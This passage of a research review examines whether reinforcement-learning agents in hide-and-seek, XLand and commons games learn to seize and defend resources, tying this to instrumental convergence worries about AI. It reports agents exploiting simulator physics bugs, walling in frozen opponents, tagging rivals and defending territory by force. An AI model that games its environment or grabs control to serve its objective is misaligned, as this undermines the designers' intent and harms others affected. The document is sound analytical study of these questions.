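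The *Replication* paper also uses a different game. Its agents fly like drones, hiders and seekers learn by different algorithms, and the training includes a staged curriculum. One of its research questions is whether a reward designed for the specific goal speeds up the strategy. An agent rewarded for getting closer to a behaviour hasn't discovered it in the sense that matters here. Seekers earn 0.001 per frame for seeing a hider, and touching one ends the episode, so the contest over visibility has changed too. The paper is evidence that shelters appear in several games of this family, but it provides no evidence about ramps.

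Ramp defence has appeared again in several later studies, though not all of them are independent of the original team. Kanitscheider and Edwards were at OpenAI, and Yi Wu worked on both the first experiment and the study by Mei and colleagues. None of the re-implementation studies described here reports either of the last two stages, box surfing and hiders locking spare boxes in response to it.

### Food, and a surprise about who gets locked up

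Baker and colleagues wanted to know whether a second objective would change where hiders build, so they put five food pellets near the centre of the arena. After the preparation phase, each pellet gives the hiders one point per step if a hider is close to it and can see it, and no seeker can see any hider. When all five pellets meet these conditions, the hiders earn five points a step from food and one from hiding.

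Hiders learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the arena and then build their fort around the food. The first four stages appeared again, and the amount of food eaten changed with each. It fell as seekers got better at chasing, rose when hiders learned to build, levelled off when seekers learned to use ramps, and rose again when hiders learned to defend against ramps. The fort let hiders eat unseen. It wasn't needed to protect the food, since seekers gained nothing from eating it. The agents therefore adapted their use of boxes to a new aim, but hiders could still score only while hidden.

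In a second food game, a pellet disappeared when a hider reached it and another appeared somewhere else in a central square, so a fort now had to enclose the whole square. Three hiders had eight elongated boxes to build it with and faced two seekers in an arena without outer walls. The result depended on the size of the square.

- With a side one-sixth of the arena's, hiders built the large fort after about 15 billion samples, each a single step of experience.
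- With a side one-fifth of the arena's, they needed about 45 billion.
- With a side one-quarter of the arena's, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves.

Increasing the square's side from a sixth to a fifth enlarges its area by 44% and triples the training time. Increasing it from a fifth to a quarter enlarges the area by another 56%, and the behaviour disappears. Perhaps the agents couldn't finish the larger fort in time, so ignoring the food was sensible, or perhaps they could and training settled on the easier solution. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but in either case a modest change in distances determined whether the agents secured a resource that rewarded them directly.

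The third variant removed hiding. Fifty pellets lay in a central square two-thirds as wide as the arena, and only the seekers could collect them. For each pellet collected, every seeker gained three points and every hider lost three. Hiders had the first 100 of 200 steps to themselves and couldn't move during the last 60, so any protection they built had to work without them. The team expected the hiders to build a large fort covering as much food as possible, which would have physically excluded the seekers from it.

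After about 70 billion samples, the hiders had learned to push the immobilised seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and wall them in with elongated boxes. Two hiders pushed while the third followed at a distance, then fetched a box without blocking the others' way out. The researchers varied a penalty that kept hiders away from the outer walls, and the hiders learned the trap every time. With no penalty, they learned it in half the time, and one of them stayed inside with the seekers. When the penalty applied all game, they took twice as long and learned to hold an elongated box and push the seekers with it from the centre.

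The designers had frozen the seekers, but they could still be moved, and enclosing two seekers in a corner takes far fewer boxes than enclosing a square that covers almost half the floor. The designers had wrongly predicted that the agents would secure the resource at stake. A looser prediction holds up, that agents will find whatever is easiest to control among the things that decide the score, which in this game was the opponent. This is hardly reassuring for someone worried about how AI systems might treat people, but it is evidence about how agents deal with adversaries and doesn't show an interest in food.

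### Exploiting the physics

Pushing frozen seekers broke no rule of the simulator, but other behaviours depended on faults in it. Dharna and colleagues recount that early builds of hide-and-seek had no boundary, and hiders always won. After the designers fixed that, the agents exploited further errors in the physics, including the one that made box surfing possible.

The 10-point penalty for straying too far is thus a fix, and the quadrant's ban on removing objects looks like another. The designers left surfing in. So the six published stages are what agents did after the designers had changed the environment to prevent some unwanted behaviour, and different fixes would have produced a different list.

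This supports the view that the particular stages were artifacts of the environment. It doesn't show that designers can prevent resource control by leaving out the means for it, because the agents used whatever the simulator allowed, and the designers didn't know everything it allowed.

### Curious agents without rivals

Baker and colleagues also trained agents without an opponent or a game to win, rewarding them for novelty instead. In *count-based exploration*, the reward for reaching a state is 0.1/√N, where N is the number of times agents have visited that state. The first visit gives a reward of 0.1, and the hundredth gives 0.01.

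These agents' behavior depended on how a state was defined. When a state was only the boxes' positions on the floor, a single agent moved around a lot and pushed boxes. When the state also included the boxes' rotation and speed, it moved them less. Box movement dropped further with one to three agents and a state that included everything they could observe. A more elaborate method, which rewards an agent for reaching states that a second network predicts badly, did only slightly better. OpenAI describes the movements as seemingly undirected, whereas hide-and-seek agents built shelters.

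The comparison can't show that agents without rivals take no purposeful control of objects, because it removed the opponents and the goal together. An instrumental goal has to serve some other goal, and a novelty-seeker has no goal that a locked box would serve. When novelty was measured by box positions, moving boxes was itself the reward. The arenas also differed, because the novelty-seekers and their objects all started in one quarter of the playing area to leave new ground to discover. The main comparison measured how far agents and boxes moved, not whether agents locked or kept the boxes.

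A cleaner test would keep a goal and remove only the rivals that learn, for instance by asking one agent to stay out of view of fixed cameras. In the closest experiment, Kanitscheider and Edwards trained a single agent in a maze of 20 rooms without doors. The agent earned a point for every step it spent near a certain box. If the box was in another room, the agent had to use a ramp to climb a wall and then balance along the tops of the walls. About 7% of randomly drawn mazes could be solved this way. Another 7% were trivial because the agent and box started in the same room, and the other 86% were impossible. With a good teacher choosing the mazes, agents learned to use the ramp.

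Even without rivals, agents can therefore learn to use tools if their goal requires the tool and they get enough practice on tasks they can solve. The agent in the maze had no rivals to keep away from the ramp, so this experiment can't show whether an agent on its own would secure anything beyond what it was using.

### What the agents could do elsewhere

Baker and colleagues tested whether the hide-and-seek agents had learned something general about securing objects that would transfer to other tasks. They built five tasks with the same kinds of objects and the same actions, trained the hide-and-seek agents further on each, and compared them with agents trained from scratch and agents pretrained to seek novelty.

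| Test | Task | Result for hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | Watch six boxes slide out of sight behind walls and report how many went each way | Slightly worse than novelty-trained agents |
| Lock and Return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and return to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential Lock | Lock four boxes in an order that the agent must discover, using ramps to cross between rooms | Slightly better than both |
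| Construction From Blueprint | Place boxes on one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter Construction | Enclose a cylinder with boxes | Same final score as training from scratch, reached slightly more slowly |

The result in the last row is surprising because hiders spend their training building shelters. OpenAI writes that the agent clearly has the skill of placing objects precisely but "does not have the capability to use this skill in other contexts" with little further training. It thinks the agents' skills are entangled, so training can't easily separate handling a box from the rest of playing hide-and-seek.

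The team also tested agents from each of the six stages. On Lock and Return, performance rose steadily from stage to stage, and sixth-stage agents did 20% better than first-stage agents. The researchers attributed this to better memory. On the two building tasks, the stage made little difference. First-stage agents, which had not yet learned to use boxes, did about as well as agents that had been locking ramps for hundreds of millions of games. In Object Counting, first-stage agents did best, and later ones lost the ability.

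This is some indirect evidence against a general habit of securing objects. Before each test, the researchers replaced the last layer of the network, which turns its internal state into actions, with random numbers. Any tendency to lock nearby objects would have been lost or badly scrambled before the test began. In Object Counting, the agent couldn't act at all and only had to answer a question. Two of the other tests gave five points for locking a box, so locking there would show that the agent had understood the reward. The tests measure how quickly agents relearn a skill, and a general habit of securing objects could have little effect on that speed.

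A direct test would put an unmodified hider in an arena with boxes and ramps but no seekers, and count what it locks. The closest the team came was to run trained agents, with no further training, in hide-and-seek games with more hiders, ramps or boxes than they had trained on. With four to six hiders instead of at most three, or three or four ramps instead of two, the hiders' reward fell only gradually. Extra boxes made even less difference. The hiders' response to ramps evidently didn't depend on there being exactly two, though the team plotted reward and not the number of ramps locked.

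The agents' behaviour carried over to a more crowded version of the same game, but their building skill barely transferred to related tasks that used the same objects. Baker and colleagues expect better results from environments varied enough that agents have to use a skill in many contexts.

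## XLand: agents trained across a very large space of games

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained in DeepMind's XLand, a far more varied environment than hide-and-seek. Each agent played hundreds of thousands of games, with goals that changed from game to game, and the team then tested it on games it had never played.

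Changing the goal matters for the dispute about resources because hide-and-seek teams may contest the ramps only to control who can see whom. That explanation would not be enough if one agent contested the same objects under thousands of goals, including goals unrelated to them. Varying the goal can also produce evidence against the instrumental convergence thesis, since the agent has many chances to leave the objects alone.

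Some XLand goals do reward possession itself, though, so what a behaviour shows depends on the agent's goal at the time.

### How a game is put together

A task in XLand has three parts: a world, a goal for each player, and the other players, whom the researchers call co-players.

A program generates each world by laying out floor tiles at up to six heights, joining the levels with ramps and scattering movable objects. The objects are cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in black, purple or yellow. Stooke and colleagues estimate that a world of nine by nine tiles allows more than 10¹⁶ layouts. Up to three players move around in the world and can pick up and carry objects.

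Each player also has one of two gadgets. The freeze gadget fixes an object in place for 5 seconds. The tagging gadget removes an object or a player from the world for 3 seconds, after which it reappears where it started the game. Both gadgets are designed to deny things to other players, but their effects wear off within seconds, unlike the lock in hide-and-seek.

The agent receives a small colour image from its own point of view and a coded description of its goal. It doesn't receive the other players' goals, so it can't tell directly whether another player is a rival. It doesn't receive its reward either, so it has to work out from the image whether it has met its goal.

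The goals use four relations: *near* (within a metre), *on* (touching a particular floor), *see* (having a clear view) and *hold* (carrying). Applying these to the players, the floors and nine of the objects gives 212 basic conditions, such as "I hold the yellow sphere" or "the black cube is near the purple pyramid". Each condition is true (1) or false (0) at any moment. Only 18 of the 212 are about holding something.

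A goal groups conditions into options, and the player earns a point at each step in which every condition of at least one option is true. If φᵢⱼ is the jth condition of option i, the reward is

r = maxᵢ [ minⱼ φᵢⱼ ]

The minimum is 1 only if all the conditions in an option are true, and the maximum is 1 if any option succeeds. In an example from Stooke and colleagues, the player must either hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or be near the yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who isn't holding it. Call the conditions A (I hold the purple sphere), B (I am near the yellow sphere), C (I see the opponent) and D (the opponent isn't holding the yellow sphere). Then

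r = max[ min(A, B), min(B, C, D) ]

Here is how the reward might change over a game:

| What is happening | A | B | C | D | Option 1 | Option 2 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent carries the purple sphere far from the yellow one, with an empty-handed opponent in view | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It drops the purple sphere and walks over to the yellow one | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
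| The opponent picks up the yellow sphere, still within a metre of the agent | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent fetches the purple sphere and stays close to the opponent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the third row, the agent loses its point just because the opponent picked up the yellow sphere. The agent never needed to hold the sphere itself, but who holds it now affects its score. The agent could take the sphere away, or let the opponent keep it, as in the last row. Tagging the opponent is less useful, because the agent can't see a player who has left the world.

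A game lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, so no player can score more than 900. The discount factor is 0.99, so a point 69 steps (about nine seconds) away counts for half as much as an immediate one, and a point a minute away counts for about 1% as much. In hide-and-seek, a point at the end of the game still counted for more than half as much as one at the start. XLand agents therefore have little incentive to secure an object for use much later, so XLand is a poor place to look for stockpiling, however varied its goals are.

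### Choosing games the agent can almost play

Many randomly generated games are too easy or too hard for a given agent to learn from, so the team used *dynamic task generation* to filter them. The system proposed a game, and the agent and a player that acted at random each tried it ten times. The game was used for training only if the agent rarely scored highly, the agent usually beat the random player, and the random player did badly. In one example from Stooke and colleagues, a game is rejected if the agent scores more than 450 on any of its ten tries. The thresholds changed during training. A population of agents learned side by side, and the system periodically replaced weaker agents with copies of stronger ones, making small random changes to their settings.

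The team trained five generations in this way. Each generation after the first began by partly imitating the previous generation's best agent, which also joined the pool of co-players. In the first two generations, agents earned reward whenever their goal changed from unmet to met or back again. An agent whose goal was to hold a sphere would score each time it picked the sphere up or dropped it. This rewarded agents for handling objects, which OpenAI's hide-and-seek never did, but it also taught them to drop objects they were meant to hold. The last three generations learned from the ordinary reward.

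DeepMind (2021) also credits the design of the network, which estimates how well the agent is likely to do on each part of a goal and uses those estimates to guide its attention. According to DeepMind, each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds across 200 billion steps.

Scores on different games aren't comparable, so the team divided the agent's score on each game by an estimate of the best score, based on a set of previously trained agents. It then ranked the games from the agent's worst to its best.

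- *Participation* is the share of test tasks in which the agent scored at least one point. The final agent reached 95%. Stooke and colleagues found that people couldn't score in the remaining tasks either, most of which required forcing another player to hold something or to stand on a certain floor.
- At the 10th percentile, the final agent scored 82%, so on nine games out of ten it reached at least 82% of the reference score.
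- At the median, it scored 112%. It could exceed 100% because the reference was the best of the earlier agents and not a perfect player.

The second generation had already reached 91% participation, but it scored only 23% at the 10th percentile and 79% at the median. Since the agents could already score in nearly all games, most of the later improvement came from playing them better.

These skills also helped in new games more than hide-and-seek skills did. On a selection of hand-built games kept out of training, the agent averaged at least 39% of the best possible score with no further training, and 77% after half an hour of it. Agents trained from scratch for the same half hour reached 9%, and most never scored.

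From the third generation on, the games in training became more competitive, with stronger opponents and fewer options per goal. This was an unprogrammed side effect of the filter, probably because a capable rival keeps a game difficult, so contested games pass the filter for longer than uncontested ones. The final agent had therefore trained disproportionately on goals that conflicted with those of other players, and its behaviour towards them reflects that.

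### Tagging, taking and pushing

Stooke and colleagues describe four behaviours that are relevant to resource control. They scored agents on the hand-built games, but they based their descriptions of these behaviours on watching play and don't give counts.

| Behaviour | Evidence | Did the goal reward possession? |
|---|---|---|
| Tagging a player who holds an object relevant to the agent's goal | Observed in general play | Not necessarily, since the goals varied |
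| Taking the yellow sphere from a rival | Observed in one hand-built game | Yes, agents scored for holding a sphere |
| Pushing rivals off a hill | Observed in one hand-built game | Yes, agents scored for being alone at the top |
| Freezing a slab to use as a ramp | Observed in one detailed case study | No, XLand goals never mention slabs |

Tagging comes closest to supporting the convergence reading. The agent tags another player who is holding an object involved in the agent's own goal, regardless of what that player intends to do with it. This one response serves many different goals, but it sets both players back when the other player is carrying the object to where the agent wants it.

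An agent that can't see other players' goals has to guess them, and in competitive games a player who has picked up the agent's object is usually a threat. The habit of tagging such players may simply work well across the mixture of games in training. Comparing how often the agent tags in cooperative and competitive games would help show whether there is more to it. The habit is also limited to objects that matter for the current goal. Under convergent acquisition, the agent would also show some interest in other things, at least those that could be useful.

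The yellow sphere comes from a version of rock-paper-scissors. Each player can pick up a yellow, purple or black sphere. Purple beats yellow, black beats purple and yellow beats black. In the test, the opponent always tried to hold yellow. The best agent of the fourth generation picked a sphere more or less at random, and scored nothing when it picked black. The final agent took the yellow sphere from the opponent and kept it while the opponent tried to get it back.

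Since this game rewards holding a sphere, we can infer little about instrumental goals from the theft alone. It is more interesting that neither agent sought out the purple sphere, which would have scored just as well and left the opponent nothing to take back by force. An agent that had worked out the rules would probably have preferred purple, so the theft looks more like a habit of going for objects a rival is holding.

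In *King of the Hill*, a player scores while it is on the top floor and the other player isn't. Agents of both generations stayed on the top floor once they reached it, and pushed the other player away when it came near. This is exclusion, but the need to keep the rival off is nearly explicit in the goal, although the agents had to discover pushing for themselves.

Stooke and colleagues sampled 180,000 moments from test games and recorded, among other things, whether the agent was holding an object. They used these records to show that the network represents this. They could also have used them to test more directly for resource acquisition, by measuring how often the agent held objects that its goal didn't mention and whether it did so more with a rival nearby. They weren't studying that question and report no such figures.

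### The slab that became a ramp

In the fourth behaviour, the agent had to get near a purple pyramid on a higher floor, in a world with no ramp up to it. The world generator used in training always made such areas accessible, so the agent had never faced this problem. It looked for a way up, then began throwing objects around. After about five seconds, a slab landed leaning against the upper floor. The agent froze it, walked up it and reached the pyramid.

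Slabs are the only objects that no XLand goal mentions, so this one could help the agent only as a means to something else. That makes this as clear an example of instrumental object use as any in hide-and-seek, and a clearer one than the theft of the sphere. It isn't evidence of securing resources against others, because the agent froze the slab to stand on it and showed no sign of keeping it from a rival.

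Whether the XLand agents' behavior counts as tool use is disputed. In a forum post, *Did they or didn't they learn tool use*, a reader pointed out that DeepMind's video shows agents reaching otherwise inaccessible places several times, but the paper lists a score of zero for the hand-built game "Tool Use Climb 1", in which the agent has to use objects to reach a higher floor. The reader was most impressed by the apparent tool use and wondered whether DeepMind had cherry-picked the examples in the video.

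The two reports can both be true, since an agent can succeed in one world and fail in another. But the paper gives no success rate for the kind of world where the agent succeeded, and its other results on building are mixed. The agent scored in a game where it had to cross a gap to reach an object, but failed when the gap was wider. It also failed in worlds where it needed several ramps to climb several floors. In some gap games it fell into the chasm and couldn't get out. Stooke and colleagues suggest that it behaved as if it couldn't get trapped, which had always been true in training.

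The order of events in the slab episode is another reason to doubt that the agent froze the slab because it recognised a ramp. The agent's network constantly estimates how much reward is still to come. In the account, this estimate jumped when the agent saw the pyramid with the frozen slab in front of it, a moment after the freeze. If the agent had already recognised a ramp, one might expect the estimate to have risen sooner. Perhaps the agent often freezes things that land in odd positions. Stooke and colleagues are also cautious about the throwing, which they think could be a search for a hidden ramp or just a tendency to move things around when nothing else works.

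The agent could evidently recognise and use a ramp it had made, in a kind of world it had never encountered, but there is much less evidence that it set out to make one. One commenter in a LessWrong thread on DeepMind's result described the agents as having a toolbox of strategies they can apply to different situations, such as moving things around until something works. This fits the slab episode better than either deliberate construction or pure luck. Another commenter argued that to judge how general the agents are, we have to separate what was new in a test from what they had practised repeatedly in training. Here, walking up slopes and freezing objects were familiar from training, and only the lack of a ready-made ramp was new.

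### Agents that left things to others

Some measurements are evidence against a drive to take control. Stooke and colleagues saved 13 copies of the final agent during its training, one every 10 billion steps, and had them play three games in all 169 pairings, including each copy with itself. The copies had never trained against one another.

In the first game, one player scores for putting either a purple or a yellow sphere on the orange floor. The other scores only for putting the yellow sphere on the grey floor. Both spheres are equally far from the players, so the first player's only reason to choose purple is to avoid a fight over yellow. Each pairing played 1,000 times, all in a single world.

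When an agent played against a copy of itself, it avoided the conflict more often as training went on, and its score stayed about the same. The earliest version of the agent didn't avoid conflict, and it scored less and less as its opponents became more experienced.

This goes against the simple expectation that more capable agents will take more. It is weaker evidence against the thesis, because the agent gave up nothing by leaving the yellow sphere alone. Unlike in hide-and-seek, it didn't lose points when the other player succeeded. The result suggests that contests over objects depend heavily on whether one player's gain is another's loss. But this was only one world, and some feature of its layout could have made the purple sphere more attractive.

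The second game imitates *Chicken*, a standard game theory problem in which each of two players does best by standing firm while the other gives way, but both do badly if neither gives way. Each pairing played it once in each of 1,000 worlds. Copies cooperated more with themselves as they trained, but they were more likely to try to dominate copies from very early in training.

The second finding, that the agent cooperates with equals and dominates the weak, sounds roughly like what people who worry about powerful AI have in mind, but no player in this game takes or keeps anything. "Dominating" means being the only player who can see a yellow pyramid while certain other objects are in line with each other, and "cooperating" requires the other player to see the pyramid.

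The payoffs are also milder than the nominal ones, which give 2 points to a player that dominates a cooperator and 1 to the cooperator. XLand can't award more than one point per step, so the team represented the 2 as two different ways of earning the same point. A cooperator gets its 1 point whether or not the other player dominates, so being dominated doesn't reduce its reward.

Stooke and colleagues explain this by saying that cooperation needs two capable players. Under the game's rules, if a weak player wanders off and doesn't look at the pyramid, cooperation is impossible and domination is the only way to score. The stronger agent may therefore not be treating weak players differently. A fair test would need a game in which a weak partner can still do its share.

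### Hiding without locks

The third game was hide-and-seek, with one hider and one seeker, also in 1,000 worlds. It wasn't among the training games, although agents had trained on games in which their goal was to see another player who was trying to do something else. Later copies were better at both hiding and seeking, but the two skills improved in alternation. For a time the newest copies were the best hiders while the best seeker was still an early copy. Then the seekers improved, and the lead changed several more times. Baker and colleagues saw a similar alternation when hiders and seekers trained against each other. The XLand copies never trained against each other as hiders and seekers, and Stooke and colleagues suppose that they learned the new strategies in other games.

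The strategies look different from those of OpenAI's hiders, which locked the boxes and ramps and stayed put. On a hand-built map, the best agent of the fourth generation hid by moving about rather randomly. The final agent kept moving and put terrain between itself and the seeker, often by going up a ramp and around to the far side of a platform, which forced the seeker to go around after it. DeepMind mentions agents using objects to block another player's view, but Stooke and colleagues report no measurement of this.

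Some of the difference must come from the rules. A shelter is worth building if locks hold for a whole game, but not if a freeze wears off after 5 seconds and the hider has to keep renewing it on every object. OpenAI's hiders also had a preparation phase and millions of games of practice, while the XLand agent was playing a game it hadn't practised. This is reasonable support for the artifact reading of locking in particular, though with so many differences at once, the comparison can't show which of them mattered.

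### When the goal changes halfway

Another test, designed to measure adaptability, also bears on whether agents keep pursuing old goals. The researchers took 500 games with a single-condition goal, made them 50% longer, and replaced the goal after the first third. Although the agents had never encountered a goal change during a game, after the change they scored almost exactly as well as agents whose memory the researchers had wiped at that moment.

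So the agent didn't keep pursuing its old goal, at least not enough to affect its score. Bostrom's list of instrumental subgoals includes keeping one's goals unchanged, and this agent shows no sign of that. But the network's design makes the result less surprising. The part that remembers earlier observations never receives the goal, which enters only at a later stage. Once the goal changes, the old one is gone from the network's input, and the memory holds at most indirect traces of it. Stooke and colleagues think this design is probably why the agent copes so well with the change.

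The test also never required the agent to defend anything, because the other players stood still throughout. The most informative test of resource control would change the agent's goal to something unrelated while it was guarding a sphere from a rival. If it kept guarding the sphere, that would suggest that protecting objects had become an aim in its own right.

### A second XLand

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) extends the environment to XLand 2.0 and uses it to train an agent called AdA (Adaptive Agent). A task can now consist of several trials. The world resets between trials but the agent's memory doesn't, so the agent can use what it found out in earlier trials. XLand 2.0 also adds *production rules*, which can be visible to the players or partly or completely hidden, in which case the agent has to experiment.

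The examples of what these tasks demand are experimentation, tool use and division of labour. Securing resources isn't among them, but the design would suit a test of it. In the first trial, an agent could find out whether a stock of some object was useful, or whether a rival would take objects left unguarded. Its behaviour in the next trial would show whether it collected and guarded things because of what it had learned or regardless of it. In the original XLand, each game started from scratch, so an agent that hoarded as a precaution could look exactly like one that hoarded out of habit.

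## Games with a shared resource: scarcity, exclusion and territory

In hide-and-seek, a ramp scores no points, and hiders want it only because of what seekers can do with it. In another family of games, agents compete for the reward itself, earning a point for each apple they pick. These games reveal less about how agents come to value resources, because collecting apples is already the objective. Most of them don't reward agents for keeping others away. They are also simple enough for researchers to change one quantity at a time, such as the food supply or the number of agents, and see when agents start excluding others.

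### Scarce apples and a beam

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents on a game called Gathering. Apples grow on a small grid, and each one reappears a fixed number of steps after an agent picks it. Either agent can fire a beam straight ahead, and a rival hit twice is "tagged" and leaves the game for a set time. Neither agent gains or loses points from a hit, so the only possible motive for firing is competition over the apples.

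The researchers varied how long apples took to return and how long a tagged agent stayed away. They trained each pair for 40 million steps and measured aggression as the number of shots divided by the time both agents were in play. Agents fired often if apples were scarce or removal lasted long, and less if apples were plentiful and removal was brief. The differences appeared early, and later changes in the firing rate were almost always increases.

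The benefit of removing a rival depends on both how long the removal lasts and how fast apples grow. As a rough example, suppose the patch yields one apple every four steps and two agents share the apples equally. An agent that spends five steps aiming loses about 0.6 apples, but removing its rival for 25 steps gains it about three. If the removal lasts only five steps, the gain equals the loss. If apples grow faster than one agent can pick them, removal gains nothing however long it lasts.

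Leibo and colleagues then matched agents trained in mild conditions against agents trained in harsh ones and recorded what each earned. Most of the settings that met their definition of a social dilemma were prisoner's dilemmas, in which each agent does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither attacked. Two attackers take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, but a peaceful agent facing an attacker never does. An agent may therefore fire to get more apples or to avoid being shut out itself, and the rate of fire doesn't distinguish these motives.

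In Gathering, larger neural networks fired at rivals more than smaller ones did at every level of scarcity, according to DeepMind's summary of the work, *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017). The paper's explanation is that hitting a moving rival is difficult to learn, whereas picking apples hardly depends on what the rival is doing. In the paper's second game, Wolfpack, two wolves earn more by catching prey together, and the larger networks cooperated more because hunting together was the harder skill. Extra capacity helped agents learn the harder strategy in each game, so the Gathering result does not show that more capable agents generally fight harder over resources.

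Agents that gave more weight to later rewards fired more readily, except where apples were very abundant. One would expect this if an attack brings its benefit only afterwards. Agents that learned from a larger store of past play fired less, and Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the agents becoming better at dodging.

### Apples that can run out

In Gathering, the apples always grow back. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) made regrowth depend on how many apples agents leave behind. An empty spot refills with a probability set by the number of apples within two squares of it.

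| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait if nothing nearby changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Never |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

Once agents have taken every apple in an area, it stays bare for the rest of the 1,000-step game. An agent playing alone on a small map learned to harvest without exhausting the apples. With several agents, one agent's restraint mostly benefits the others, because whoever picks an apple keeps all of its value while slower regrowth affects everyone.

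Agents again have a beam, and one hit removes another agent for 25 steps. Firing it earns no direct reward and takes some time away from picking. Perolat and colleagues used four measures because one agent's score is a poor guide to the state of the group.

- *Efficiency* is the number of points all the agents together collect per step.
- *Equality* is one minus the Gini coefficient, the usual measure of income inequality: E = 1 − ΣᵢΣⱼ|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N ΣᵢRᵢ), where Rᵢ is agent i's total and N is the number of agents. It is 1 if all earn the same, and 1/12 if one agent in twelve earns everything.
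- *Sustainability* is the average step at which agents collect apples. A steady harvest gives about 500. A group that strips the map early scores far less.
- *Peace* is the average number of agents in play, so it falls as agents remove one another.

On an open map, learning went through three phases. In the first, which lasted about 900 games, the agents got better at finding dense patches of apples and stopped using the beam because it brought them no benefit. Apples stayed plentiful. In the second, the agents became so good at harvesting that they stripped the map about halfway through each game. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random.

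From about game 1,500 the totals recovered because the agents began tagging each other with the beam, at first only when apples were very scarce and later at increasing levels of abundance. Peace fell while efficiency and sustainability rose, eventually to slightly above their levels before the collapse. Some agents were always out of the game, so fewer were picking and the apples had time to regrow. When the researchers trained agents without the beam, the harvest stayed much less sustainable.

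Each agent learned to get rivals out of its way, and conservation was a side effect. Agents also came to shoot rivals when the resource was plentiful, but this isn't clear evidence that they sought control even when it no longer served a purpose, since on this map removing a rival early keeps it from running down the stock later.

### One armed agent among twelve

To test whether an agent would keep part of the map for itself, Perolat and colleagues next ran games in which only one of the twelve agents could use the beam. That agent learned to control one area and shoot others that entered it. It moved around a smaller part of the map than the unarmed agents did, collected more apples and generally kept the stock in its area healthy, while the other eleven exhausted the rest of the map. This is exclusion as this report uses the term, and the agent learned it without any reward for holding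 territory.

The researchers write that to give an agent the chance to exclude others they "had to provide it with an advantage". This admission supports the reading that the territory was an artifact of the game's design. The territory appeared after the designers had given one agent a monopoly on force, and that agent's behaviour shows how much the monopoly benefited it in the game they had built.

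Someone who holds the convergence reading can reply that, although the designers supplied the means, the agent found the use for it without being told where to stand. For an agent far more powerful than its neighbours, most resources are also like Carlsmith's cheque across the street, and people who worry about advanced AI worry mainly about that sort of inequality. The experiment supports the claim that a learner that maximises only its own score may well take a share of an exhaustible supply and defend it if it has a decisive advantage. It does not show how often AI systems will have such an advantage.

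The agent held one corner and left the rest of the map to the others, perhaps because it couldn't watch more ground or pick more apples than that area supplied. Its careful harvesting may not generalise, since *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that unequal power led to earlier and more frequent collapse in a commons game for language models.

In a further experiment, Perolat and colleagues let all twelve agents shoot and varied the walls. Inequality rose on maps whose apple regions had a single entrance, where the first agent to learn to keep others out of a region could take most of the rewards for a long time. The others eventually caught up on the basic map, but they never did on a map where one region was richer than the rest. Learning first brought no such benefit on maps with extra entrances or no walls. Equally equipped agents can therefore learn to exclude others if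 the territory is easy to defend. This weakens the remark that exclusion requires an advantage, but it does little to weaken the view that exclusion is an artifact of the environment's design, because the designers also drew the walls.

After 3,000 games of training, an agent earned more reward by using the beam than by not using it, whatever the other agents did, so the stable outcome was for all twelve to use it. The group's total reward would have been highest if only five had used it.

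### When holding ground earns points

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a DeepMind suite of more than 50 multi-agent games, built to test how trained agents cope with unfamiliar partners. In its three Territory games, the objective is to possess walls, which players claim by painting them. Once the paint has dried for 25 steps, each wall gives reward at random, at a rate of 0.01 per step, so a wall held for 1,000 steps yields about ten points. Two hits from a beam destroy a wall, and two hits on a player remove that player for the rest of the game and release all its walls.

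The designers reward agents in this game for claiming walls, so wall-claiming is not evidence of instrumental goals. The aggression is more informative. For some tests, the designers wanted opponents that attack their neighbours and take their walls. They trained these opponents on the ordinary reward, with no bonus for attacking, alongside other agents that did receive a bonus for shooting, and the opponents became aggressive. Other opponents in the same game claim moderate territories and mostly tolerate their neighbours. Both kinds play by the same rules and have the same beam, which suggests that an agent's training partners can matter as much as the actions the game allows.

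The suite also contains descendants of the commons game. In one, each apple region has a single entrance, and in another, defending a region takes two cooperating agents. Agapiou and colleagues describe the tests for these games as if exclusion were the best available solution. Agents could in principle take turns and earn as much with less inequality, but the team has never seen agents learn this spontaneously. This is some evidence that exclusion is easier to learn when entrances are narrow. Turn-taking also would not have scored higher than exclusion on the suite's main metric, which doesn't measure how the points are divided.

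### More agents, less food

The number of agents sharing the supply also affects whether it lasts. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, used the suite's open commons game, Commons Harvest, and added agents one at a time, training them for 9,000 games at each stage. In all five runs, two to four agents kept the apples growing. Groups of five to seven quickly ate all the apples, and none grew back, because each agent's share of the damage had become small enough to give it an incentive to overharvest.

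Perolat's agents escaped a similar collapse by shooting one another with a beam. Willis's agents also had a beam, in Melting Pot's version of the game, but they settled into the depleted state. The two teams used different learning algorithms and maps, and either could explain the different outcomes. Either way, a shortage and a weapon together don't guarantee that agents will learn to exclude one another.

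Scarcity can also lead agents to produce food. In *Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents*, Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues (2026) built a world with a nourishing plant that weeds tend to crowd out and a less nourishing wild plant that grows by itself. Agents can carry seeds and water, harvest and protect plants, but they have no action that removes a rival. Small groups learned to weed, water and stay in one place only if wild food was scarce and the discount factor was high (0.999 in the successful example). When wild food was plentiful they kept foraging, and with a lower discount factor they never discovered farming.

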